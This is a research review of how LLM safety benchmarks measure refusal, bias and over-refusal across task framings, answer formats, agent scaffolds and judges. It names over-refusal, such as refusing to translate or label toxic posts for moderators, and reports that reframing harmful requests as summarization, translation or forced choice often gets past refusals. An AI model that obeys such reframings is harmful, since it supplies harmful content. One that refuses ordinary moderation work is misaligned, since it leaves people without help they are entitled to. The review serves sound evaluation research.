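Benchmarks labelled as measuring the same safety concept were only weakly correlated. Their correlations were on average 0.29 lower than those between benchmarks labelled with the same capability concept, such as reasoning or knowledge. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had near-zero or negative correlations. The researchers don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several legitimate concepts.

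In a second analysis, the researchers used individual responses to compare two Rasch models for each pair of benchmarks, one with a single shared trait and one with a separate trait for each benchmark. They measured how well each model predicted passes and fails by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen fail. Separate traits raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for two capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for two safety benchmarks with the same label. The gain for two refusal benchmarks was 0.021, only slightly more than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so by this measure refusing harmful requests is almost as much a single trait as reasoning is.

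Discriminant validity was also a problem, because benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The clearest example is the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias test. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Among the study's bias measures, it was the only one OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

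The study also found that the choice of benchmark can affect scores more than the concept being measured. Gender and race bias scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than gender bias scores from different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the gender bias scores should have correlated more strongly.

Its result on judges appears to support the rival explanation for the three factors, but the comparison of judges is almost the same as a comparison of refusal with capability. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a language-model judge predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept. In this set, however, all but one of the refusal benchmarks have language-model judges, and none of the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks do. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also rank models alike, which in this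 analysis favors the judge over the concept as the explanation. The one refusal benchmark without a language-model judge, a multiple-choice test, grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks, but a single benchmark is weak evidence, and it differs from the other refusal benchmarks in answer format as well as scoring.

The researchers also replaced one language-model judge with another on four benchmarks, and all their main results held, so the quirks of one judge are less likely to explain those results. The swap doesn't test the difference between a language-model judge and a phrase search, which is the difference that matters for AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

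Models that scored better on refusal again tended to score worse on over-refusal, the tendency to turn away harmless requests, with an average correlation of −0.42. Modeling separate traits raised the AUC by 0.062 for these pairs of benchmarks, more than for any other pair of concepts. This gain is not strong evidence for two traits, because a Rasch model with one shared trait cannot represent two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' factor analysis can, and it places refusal and over-refusal at opposite ends of a single trait. Testing whether a second trait remains would require reversing the over-refusal scores before fitting the shared trait. The researchers mention reversing scores for privacy and unsafe behavior, whose benchmarks correlate negatively with capability, but not for over-refusal.

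## The same harmful content in summarization, translation, classification and code tasks

A benchmark may count both instructions for building a bomb and a translation of a bomb manual as successful attacks, and each raises the attack success rate (ASR) by the same amount. But the harms differ, because the person who asked for instructions learns something new, while the person who asked for a translation already had the manual. The table shows what a success means in four common task framings.

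| Task framing | What usually counts as a success | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | The model condenses a harmful text | A shorter version of a text the user already has |
| Translation | The model puts a harmful text into another language | The same content for new readers |
| Classification | The model names the text's topic, tone or type | One label |
| Code | The model writes a malicious program | Possibly a working tool |

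Chu and colleagues measured how closely harmful outputs followed the user's text, from 1 (not at all) to 5. Translations averaged 4.94 and summaries 4.96, so they added almost nothing to that text. A translation can still do harm by reaching new readers. The team cites a man convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, partly for translating extremist books and videos into English.

A classification label reveals far less information. In one task that Fu and colleagues used, the model had to choose among five labels (business, science and technology, world news, sport and none of these), so its answer conveyed at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. A spammer could learn more by rewording a message until a filter lets it through, but that takes many attempts, and the harm comes from the filter's mistakes.

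A single harmful response can be much worse when it is code. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), Young and Moody contrast a chat model that describes a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, with a coding model that writes a working one, since someone still has to turn the description into a tool.

Even within code tasks, success can mean different things. Of the 6,675 prompts Young and Moody collected from eight sources, 1,377 come from a benchmark in which a developer makes an innocent request. The benchmark tests whether the model's code contains the address of a scam website. The user is the victim, so the safe response is code without that address rather than a refusal.

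### Whether refusal is the safe response

Content moderators need models that correctly label threats, slurs and extremist propaganda. If a model refuses to classify a threat, the moderator has no label and the threat may stay online. The dangerous mistake is to label a harmful text as harmless. A benchmark that counts every completed classification as a successful attack would give a perfect score to a model that refuses them all and is therefore useless to moderators.

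*Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes moderation systems that translate a post into a language their classifier handles well and then check it for toxicity. When a safety-trained model refuses to translate a toxic post, the post never reaches the classifier. Replacing Llama 3 with a model fine-tuned for translation lowered the refusal rate in every language tested.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) separates whether the text is toxic from whether the task is acceptable, which a refusal rate mixes. Its task is to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language. Because this task is acceptable, every refusal counts as an error, however toxic the post. Chu and colleagues would count many of these refusals as correct, since they expect a model to stop when a harmless task contains harmful material.

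OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids them to produce restricted content, such as practical instructions for making weapons, except in some cases where they transform content the user supplied (OpenAI, 2025). Sexual content involving minors has no such exception. OpenAI also accepts that its models will sometimes give information in one framing that they would refuse in another. For example, they should explain common shoplifting methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft, but refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting.

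An OpenAI model that translates a harmful text may be following its developer's rules and still fail Chu and colleagues' test. Neither standard is wrong, but a higher attack success rate for translation than for direct questions could reflect a deliberate policy, so it is clearer to report refusal rates separately from arguments about when a model should refuse.

### Eight tasks on Llama 2

Fu and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these tasks in 2023 and published it at a conference in 2024. They used an automated jailbreak to make two models answer about 520 harmful requests, many of them several times, and kept 6,985 of the answers. They then gave each answer to two sizes of Llama 2 with instructions for different tasks. The table shows how often each model did the task instead of refusing, calculated from other percentages in the paper.

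| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 26.0% | 28.5% |
| Label the sentiment | 18.9% | 19.7% |
| Correct the capital letters | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Answer a question about the text | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| Label the topic | 12.7% | 16.6% |
| No instruction, only the text | 11.6% | 11.2% |
| Predict the next sentence | 8.7% | 15.6% |
| Translate into Chinese | 7.7% | 10.5% |

Both models summarized most often and translated least often. The pattern was similar when the team averaged the 7B model's results over five wordings of each instruction. The 7B model also failed to name a topic for 87% of the texts, which would make it nearly useless for moderation.

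Fu and colleagues expected the models to refuse most often when the output would be most harmful. They scored the outputs with a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers. Summaries, translations and texts with corrected capitalization scored highest because they keep much of the original, while sentiment labels scored low. Of these three high-scoring tasks, however, the models often refused only translation, and summarizing and correcting capitalization were among the tasks they refused least.

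The gap between tasks also depends on how toxic the texts are. The 7B model summarized 17.4% of the 1,000 most toxic texts and translated 2.3%, so the odds of a summary were about nine times the odds of a translation. For the 1,000 least toxic texts, the rates were 39.0% and 19.0%, an odds ratio of 2.7. If asking for a summary instead of a translation raised the odds of compliance by the same factor for every text, the two ratios should be similar. Variation within each group can distort the ratios, so the difference between them may indicate differential item functioning (DIF) but does not establish it.

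Two other sets of texts show this more clearly. On 1,000 texts chosen to cover varied topics, the 7B model translated 10.1% and answered questions about 10.2%. On 1,000 long harmful answers from a dataset called BeaverTails, it translated 7.7% and answered questions about 30.4%. Because the model answered questions about the second set much more often but translated it slightly less often, no single adjustment for the task would make the two rates comparable. Part of the difference may come from the questions, which a program generated separately for each text.

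The Gemini result quoted at the start of this report, 28 texts summarized and 4 translated, is much weaker evidence than it looks. Fu and colleagues sent all 100 texts in one long conversation, so Gemini's earlier replies stayed in its context, and a few early refusals may have led to more. When they started a new conversation for each text, Gemini summarized 42 and translated 39. Chance could easily explain a difference of three texts out of 100, regardless of how many texts Gemini both summarized and translated. The evidence that models refuse translation more often than summarization therefore comes almost entirely from Llama 2.

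The choice of models also matters. Fu and colleagues tried three other open models, Vicuna, ChatGLM2 and Falcon, but excluded them as not safety-trained for such tasks after finding that the models did almost every task with almost every text. Models like these would have rates close to 100% on every task, so no difference between tasks could show up.

### Explanations for the difference

Fu and colleagues suggest that models process harmful texts at all because refusal training concentrates on questions and answers. Chu and colleagues found some support for this. They read 500 examples from a large public dataset used for refusal training, and none resembled a translation request.

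But the explanation doesn't account for which tasks the models refused most. Fu and colleagues note that the training that makes models useful covers both summarization and translation, which should make models willing to do either. If refusal training covers mainly questions, the models should have refused question answering most. Yet both models answered questions more often than they translated, though the 13B model did so only by a small margin. These questions were about a supplied text, unlike the open questions in refusal training, but that difference doesn't explain the low translation rate.

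The target language may explain part of the low rate. Fu and colleagues tested only translation from English into Chinese, and Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text. *MultiSlav* (2025), which covers translation between Slavic languages and English, found that the safety filters of two older commercial models blocked some sentences in one direction but not in another. For example, the English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish, but the request for a Czech translation triggered a filter. The filters blocked only 0.55% of GPT-3.5's translations and 0.12% of those by Google's PaLM 2, but the texts were mostly harmless. Translating Fu and colleagues' texts into several languages would show how much of the low rate is specific to Chinese.

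The judge could have missed some refusals because the team searched the replies for fixed refusal phrases. One of the team's Gemini examples is a refusal written in Chinese, which the search would count as a completed translation if the list contained only English phrases. Missed refusals would mean that Llama 2's true translation rate was lower than 7.7%, so they cannot explain the gap.

Text length is another possible explanation. Fu and colleagues compared the longest, the shortest and a random selection of harmful texts in BeaverTails, and the models processed the longest ones most often in six of the eight tasks. They suggest that refusal training uses mostly short prompts. But long texts may also differ in content, and Chu and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the same short text several times. The added length hardly changed the rate of harmful translations for most models,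 but it raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points for Llama 2 and 21 for Llama 3 when the input approached the maximum length. Length may therefore matter mainly for Llama models, the family that Fu and colleagues studied. It also can't explain a difference between tasks on the same texts unless it affects some tasks more than others.

### Newer models and harmful outputs

Chu and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison of tasks, with nine models that include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine tasks do not include classification or code. Averaged over the models, the share of harmful outputs was:

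- 51.2% for translation, 40.0% for summarization and 31.9% for polishing the text;
- 35.2% for explaining the text, 32.5% for writing a story from it and 26.8% for extending it;
- 14.5% for spreading its message, and 9.5% and 7.1% for two tasks in which the model writes mostly from its own knowledge.

Translation now comes out above summarization, the reverse of the order for Llama 2. One possible reason is that a rate of harmful outputs combines two things:

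share of harmful outputs = share of tasks done × share of completed tasks that the judge flags

As noted earlier, summaries may simply leave out detail. If that explained the whole gap, a refusal count would show no difference at all.

Lost detail can't be the whole explanation, however. Polishing keeps the full content of a text, so its rate should be close to translation's, but for Qwen3 it was 41.6%, far below the 74.0% for summaries. Either the model declined to polish harmful texts more often, or it toned down the language the judge flags. The judge also assessed translations in Chinese and summaries in English, and it may not be equally accurate in both languages. Counting refusals and harmful outputs separately, with some human labels for each task, would distinguish these explanations.

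Which model looks safer also depends on the task. When explaining a harmful text, Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful output 39.9% of the time and Qwen3 77.2%. In one of the tasks that rely on the model's own knowledge, the rates were 41.4% for Gemini and 2.1% for Qwen3. Across all nine models, the rankings for explaining and extending a text are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but the correlation between explaining and the own-knowledge task is only about 0.6. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, but safety with supplied material and safety with the model's own knowledge may be partly different traits.

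A further experiment by Chu and colleagues supports this distinction. They asked six older models to write posts about a fictional character, using either the supplied hateful text alone or that text and the models' own knowledge. Restricting the models to the supplied text raised the share of harmful posts by 32 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, and also raised it for Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma. The two Llama models produced no harmful posts in either condition.

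GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in 35.5% of cases on average, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that safety does not improve steadily with each version. But at least in translation and summarization, GPT-5.2 may be behaving as OpenAI intends, because OpenAI makes an exception for transforming supplied content.

Models can often recognize the harm in a text that they go on to process. When Chu and colleagues told the six older models to check the text for safety before translating it, the rate of harmful translations fell below 5% for five of them and from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in open models tested on scenarios from seven areas of wrongdoing. The share of cases in which a model identified the harm but still gave harmful guidance ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance.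 A high score for labelling harmful content is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will help with it.

Other recent refusal rates come from studies of a single task. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on direct harmful requests and found average non-compliance rates of about 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialized advice. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests to translate social-media posts and similar texts on two datasets and at most 4% on two others. Most of those posts were presumably harmless, so the translation rates aren't comparable with the rates for direct requests. Refusal also varies by type of harm, as the 48-point difference between violent crimes and specialized advice shows, so a different mix of harms could easily be mistaken for an effect of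 the task.

### Requests for malicious code

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 sets of malicious-code prompts and concludes that their refusal rates do not measure the same construct. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and their creators disagree on what kinds of malware to cover and how to score replies. None of the 13 reports a standard measure of how well several judges agreed on its refusal labels.

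They mainly distinguish requests for code, such as "write a keylogger", from requests for knowledge, such as "explain how a keylogger works". They report that, in their own unpublished benchmark, 13 coding models refused nearly all the knowledge requests but fewer of the matching code requests. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models.

A range nearly this wide could appear even if asking for code affected all models equally. Suppose one model refuses 99.9% of knowledge requests and another refuses 95%, and asking for code lowers the logit of refusal by 4 for both. The first model then refuses 94.8% of code requests and the second 25.8%. Their gaps are 5 and 69 points, almost the range that Young and Moody report. Interpreting the gaps therefore depends on small differences in how often models refuse knowledge requests, which are hard to measure when nearly all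 models refuse nearly all of them. Harder knowledge requests, which more models fail to refuse, would make those differences easier to measure.

*Code as a Weapon* used five language models to classify 4,748 of its 6,675 prompts as code requests and 1,923 as knowledge requests. An earlier panel of five other models had sorted 3,133 of the prompts, and the two panels agreed on 94% of those. Young and Moody take this agreement as evidence of a real underlying construct. It shows that judges can reliably tell the two kinds of request apart, which is useful for building a benchmark. But judges could also reliably sort prompts by length or spelling, so their agreement doesn't show that the two kinds of request measure different safety traits. That depends on how models respond to them.

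### A study that would settle it

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested measurement invariance across summarization, translation, classification and code. Existing studies supply parts of what such a test needs. Stewart and colleagues tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between developers, Zhang and colleagues modeled differences between languages, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models, but none presented the same harms in all four tasks.

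A decisive study would start with about 200 harms that someone can carry out with software, such as phishing, covert surveillance and data theft. For each harm, the researchers would write one text describing the method, then ask every model to summarize, translate and classify the text, and to write a program that carries out the method.

Unlike the other requests, the code request asks for a program and requires the model to contribute something new. To separate the effects of these two differences, the study should include a request to convert a supplied malicious program into another programming language. If models do this as readily as they translate text but refuse to write the program from a description, their refusals depend on who supplies the content. If they refuse both code requests, the kind of output matters more.

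All the framings need the same scoring standard, and the harmfulness of the output is a poor one. A classification label would almost never count as harmful, so every model would score nearly 100% safe on classification, leaving too little variation to relate those scores to any others. The common score should record whether the model did the task, refused it, or failed in some other way. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* shows why the third category is necessary: it found that outputs labeled "not harmful" can include misunderstandings and unusable text. A separate score could rate how much the output adds to what the user already had. People should check a sample of the scores in each framing to see whether the judge is equally accurate in all of them.

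Each harmful request also needs a harmless twin, such as a request to summarize a text about how companies detect phishing. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, show what one can learn from such pairs. They use two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, and a higher c means it refuses both kinds less readily.

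Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful questions and 10% of harmless ones in chat, which gives a d′ of 2.6. In translation it refuses only 50% of harmful texts. If it refuses 1% of harmless texts, d′ is still 2.3, so it distinguishes harmful from harmless texts almost as well as in chat but refuses much less readily. If it refuses 10% of harmless texts, d′ falls to 1.3, so it is worse at telling them apart. The ASR for translation is 50% in both cases.

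Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) for 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The system prompt had a much larger effect on c than on d′. All 13 models refused more readily when the system prompt stressed refusing unsafe requests than when it stressed answering directly. They tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the individual results for those models are uncertain. Changing the task may affect models differently than changing the system prompt does, but the same analysis applies.

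The number of models is manageable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete scores for 134 models. With 200 harms, the four main framings and a harmless twin for every request, testing that many models would produce about 214,000 responses, roughly a fifth of the maximum their own eight benchmarks could have produced. Stewart and colleagues did not attempt a full multigroup IRT analysis because they had too few models from each developer. A crossed study doesn't have to group models by developer, since every model answers in every framing.

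The researchers should start a new conversation for each request, to avoid the problem with Gemini, and test translation into several languages. They should also keep text length and the proportion of harmful content constant. When Chu and colleagues mixed harmful passages with harmless ones, GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations was 32 percentage points higher with 10% harmful content than with 100%.

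The competing explanations then predict different results.

| Explanation | Refusals of harmful requests | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|
| The framing only makes the test easier or harder | Shift by about the same number of logits for every harm | Nearly the same in every framing |
| Refusal training left out some tasks | Fall for most harms in those tasks, and d′ falls too | Changes if developers trained on different tasks |
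| Developers permit some tasks | Fall mainly for harms that the developer's rules allow | Changes between developers with different rules |
| The target language causes the translation gap | Fall or rise in some languages only | Changes mainly in those languages |

A factor model with one factor per framing would test the top row directly. If the factors correlate close to 1 and the loadings are equal, the framings differ only in severity, and researchers could estimate the shift and adjust for it. If the code factor correlates only weakly with the others, developers should report safety in code separately, because adjusting a summarization score would not make it measure safety in code.

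Results for classification may differ from those for the other three framings. If models refuse to label harmful texts mostly because they are overcautious, they should also refuse to label many of the matching harmless texts. A high refusal rate on classification would then be a reason to avoid using a model for moderation, even if its refusals to write malicious code are a reason to trust it with programming.

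## Multiple-choice, open-ended, reworded and agent versions of the same items

Multiple-choice items test whether a model can recognize the safer of two replies, while open-ended items test whether it responds safely itself. Benchmarks use both to measure safety, and multiple choice is cheaper to score because a program can check the answers against a key. But a model could identify the reply its developer would approve of and still help a user do harm. It could also refuse every harmful request and still be poor at judging other models' replies.

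### Recognizing a safe answer

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that language models averaged 94.9% on common open-ended safety tests but 78.3% on multiple-choice ones. The tests contained different questions, so the multiple-choice ones may have been harder. The team therefore wrote new questions on five topics, including privacy and fairness, and gave each question to 14 models in both formats. The reported percentages imply 75 questions. On average, the models passed 94.7% of them in open-ended form and 50.9% in multiple-choice form.

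As a control, Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on 100 science questions. The models got 81.5% right in open-ended form and 76.2% in multiple-choice form, so general difficulty with the multiple-choice format explains little of the safety gap. The team concluded that many models had memorized what safe answers sound like without understanding what makes them safe.

However, the scoring rule may explain part of the gap. A model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose correctly in every order the options were shown. If a question has one safe and one harmful option and the model sees both orders, random choices pass 25% of the time, and a model that always picks the first option never passes. Three of the 14 models scored 20% or less, which looks more like a habit of choosing options by position than a preference for harmful replies. The team describes this rule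 only for the safety questions, so the science questions may not have penalized that habit.

The question format changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Baichuan2-13B passed every open-ended question but only 45% of the multiple-choice ones, while Vicuna-33B passed 85% of the open-ended questions and 57% of the multiple-choice ones. After the team trained two models on the safe answers, both passed every open-ended question, but one model's multiple-choice score rose by only 12 points and the other's fell by 4. Models can evidently get better at giving safe answers without getting much better at recognizing them.

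*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful queries. Each model answered the queries directly, answered them with jailbreaks added, chose the better of a harmful and a harmless reply, and judged single replies as safe or unsafe. Every model failed more often at choosing and judging than at answering the plain queries, where no failure rate exceeded 2.7%. Jailbreaks made answering safely much harder, and some models then failed more often at answering than at choosing.

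The jailbroken queries are hard enough to rank the models, unlike the plain ones. Llama 3 8B failed on 7% of the jailbreaks and 66% of the questions that asked it to choose the better reply, whereas Qwen1.5-14B failed on 40% of the jailbreaks and 8% of the choice questions. Over all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two failure rates is about −0.15, so a model's resistance to jailbreaks is practically useless for predicting how well it chooses the better reply. Even the two recognition tasks, choosing and judging, have a rank correlation of only about 0.43.

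Some of these failures were refusals to choose rather than mistakes about safety. Llama 2 13B failed on 31.6% of the choices, but in 13.9% of all cases it had refused to choose. A refusal counts as safe when the model is responding to a harmful query but as an error when it is asked to choose between replies, so a cautious model scores well on one task and badly on the other. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut Llama 3 8B's failure rate on the choices from 66% to 23%. This suggests that many of its errors came from misunderstanding the task, although the same examples raised GPT-4's failure rate from 6% to 25%.

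### The same questions with and without options

In the format experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five newer models 220 questions, each with and without answer options. The models answered each version once directly and once through a program that collected three answers and combined them, which made 4,400 responses. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

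| Test | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

All three safety scores were higher in free text, the same direction as in the two older studies. General knowledge scores were lower, as expected if answer options help a model find the right answer. The result for facts about AI is uninformative because it comes from ten questions and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

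Every model's BBQ score rose by 3 to 9 points, to at least 97.5% in free text, so the models hardly differed in that format. On sycophancy, the models improved by very different amounts. The next table gives the share of answers that did not simply agree with the user. The first two columns come from the 70 sycophancy questions in the format experiment, and the last two from a larger experiment with about 500 multiple-choice questions, which the next part describes.

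| Model | Multiple choice (70) | Free text (70) | Direct (500) | Map-reduce (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 15.0% | 29.3% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Switching from multiple choice to free text raised the log-odds of a good answer by about 0.1 for GPT-5.2 and 1.4 for Opus, so no single correction for format could make multiple-choice and free-text scores comparable. GPT-5.2 leads in multiple choice and Opus leads in free text, which Gringras presents as evidence that the format can change how models rank.

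That reversal is uncertain because GPT-5.2's lead on the 70 questions may depend on which questions were used. Opus scored higher than GPT-5.2 on the 500 questions, also multiple choice, when both answered directly, so it might lead in both formats on a larger set. The evidence for unequal improvement is stronger, because Opus gained 30 points more than GPT-5.2 on the same questions.

### Answers from agent set-ups

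The larger experiment asked whether safety scores still hold when a model works inside a *scaffold*, a program that may call the model several times before it gives an answer. Gringras tested the five models above and Gemini 3 Pro on BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy questions, and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that look harmful. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations:

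- *ReAct* lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools.
- The *multi-agent* scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- *Map-reduce* splits the question into smaller ones, has the model answer each separately, and combines the results.

Overall, direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each changed this rate by less than one percentage point, but map-reduce lowered it to 68.6%. The drop was still 5.6 points when Gringras excluded Opus, which had helped build the study's software.

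Map-reduce had opposite effects on different benchmarks and models, which are not visible in the average. It lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points but raised scores on the XSTest and OR-Bench mix by 8.4. On the sycophancy questions, the average across models barely changed, but Opus fell by 16.8 points, from first place to third, and Llama 4 rose by 18.8. Both changes are more than five standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

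The scores also moved closer together, from a range of 38 points with direct answers to 16 with map-reduce, where four of the five models scored between 29.8% and 33.4%. This resembles the weaker loading in the earlier invented example, where a change of format made models with different trait levels look more alike. If that happened here, Llama 4 scored 30% under map-reduce because the test had become worse at telling the models apart, rather than because the model had become more independent of the user's opinions.

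Part of the effect of map-reduce comes from the change in answer format. The smaller questions rarely included the answer options, and the model saw these again only when it combined the results. Gringras tested this on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions by adding the options to every smaller question. That recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, between 40% and 66% for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and none of it for Llama 4. The added text also told the model to consider the options, so seeing them may not explain all of the recovery.

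The sycophancy questions begin with a description of the user, and the smaller questions sometimes repeated that person's politics or values. Opus avoided agreeing with the user 18.7% of the time when these details were repeated and 46.0% of the time when they were not. Opus repeated them in half of the cases and Llama 4 in a quarter. The repetition may explain the difference in Opus's results, but the two groups contain different questions, which could also be the cause.

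### What a coefficient of 0.251 means

Gringras also asked whether one could average all these scores into a single safety score for each model. *Generalizability theory* answers such questions by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. Some of it comes from lasting differences between models. The rest arises because models do better or worse in particular scaffolds or on particular benchmarks. With four set-ups (direct answers and three scaffolds) and four benchmarks, the standard coefficient is

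G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ/4 + σ²ₘᵦ/4 + σ²ᵣ/16)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance of the models' overall levels, σ²ₘₛ measures how much the differences between models depend on the set-up, σ²ₘᵦ measures how much those differences depend on the benchmark, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 would mean that the average ranks the models the same way as an average over all set-ups and benchmarks of these kinds, and a value of 0 would mean that it contains no information about that ranking.

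The estimate of G was 0.251, based on the five models with results on every benchmark. The models' levels had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points (a variance of about 0.00069). Together with G, this implies an error of about 4.5 points in each model's average, which is larger than the typical difference between models. Most of the error comes from the benchmarks. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups would raise G to 0.51.

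But the 95% interval for G runs from 0, which would make the average useless for ranking models, to 0.879, which would make it very good. That range is too wide to justify basing a release decision on such an average, or to conclude that the average is worthless. Leaving out the sycophancy questions raised the estimate to 0.58, but the interval still started at zero.

Five models are too few to estimate a variance well. Even if the models' levels were known exactly and followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. Adding questions to each benchmark would not narrow this interval.

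A low G would not mean that the individual benchmarks are unreliable either. If a model resists bias well but flatters its users, the formula counts that difference as error, even though the benchmarks may be accurately measuring two separate traits. The analysis also did not vary the answer format, so G does not show how well scores carry over from multiple choice to free text.

Gringras also reports that the benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the set-up only 0.5%. The 15.1% mostly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, with 91% safe answers on BBQ and 34% on sycophancy. Changes in the differences between models, which are what matter for comparing them, explain 1.9% of the variation when the benchmark changes and 0.5% when the set-up changes. Most of the remaining variation is between individual answers. Effects that look small on this scale can be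 large in a particular case, as the results for Opus and Llama 4 show.

### Scoring as part of the format

In the format experiment, a program read the chosen letter from each multiple-choice answer, and a language model judged the free-text answers. The differences of 5 to 20 points therefore combine changes in the question and the scoring. Gringras had a language model recheck 30 free-text answers on BBQ and found none that the judge had wrongly passed, but nobody rescored the free-text answers by hand. A lenient judge could still explain part of the improvement in sycophancy.

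Errors can also occur when a program extracts the chosen letter from a response. In a side test, one program counted the word "I" at the start of a sentence as a choice of option I. This affected only scaffolds that produced full sentences, and correcting it reduced the gap between two of them on facts about AI from 48 points to 15. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, and scoring its last stated choice instead of its first raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0% in one condition. The other models' scores hardly changed, so scoring the first choice would have made only Llama 4 look more biased.

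An earlier version of Gringras's study identified refusals by searching for keywords. When a language model replaced the keyword search, four of the study's five exploratory findings changed. A 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise, and the share of intermediate steps that seemed to leak harmful information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. Only the finding that map-reduce reduces needless refusals stayed about the same.

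Even good judges can disagree more about some models than about others. Mou and colleagues had four judges score the same six models on jailbreaks, and all four ranked the models in the same order. Switching the judge from LlamaGuard to ChatGPT raised the failure rate of ChatGPT's own answers from 15% to 39%, but that of ChatGLM3 only from 35% to 42%. In logits, the first increase is about four times the second, which a uniform difference in strictness would not explain. A difference like that could easily change the order of models that are closer together in safety.

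Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a much larger comparison. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, they ran two common judges on 5.27 million responses. Attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, and the difference varied widely even among four models derived from the same original. Such errors are a form of differential item functioning. They recommend using several judges and having people check about 100 responses for each new attack or defense. That many responses would reveal a large bias, but with an error rate of 10% the standard error is still 3 percentage points.

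### Forced choices among harmful options

*Fake Alignment* and *SG-Bench* always include a safe option, so a model that declines to choose fails. In *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), all the options are harmful, so declining is the only safe response. A model that refuses too readily would do badly on the first kind of test and well on the second, although both are multiple-choice tests of safety.

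The team wrote 300 such questions in Chinese and English and gave them to 14 models, first as open questions and then in forms that pressed harder for a choice. On the Chinese questions, the attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 31.0% for GPT-4o and from 0.0% to 72.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, but reached only 1.7% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. The open questions did not reveal the large difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek because both models almost always refused to answer them.

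Chen and colleagues did not count a response as harmful if it gave only an option letter. They also used a stricter score for responses with concrete harmful details, which has the same meaning in every format. Averaged across the models, this score rose from about 5% on open-ended questions to more than 50% on forced-choice questions in both languages, so counting a selected option as harm does not fully explain the increase. Adding an option to refuse brought the attack success rate close to zero for several of the more capable models but helped others less.

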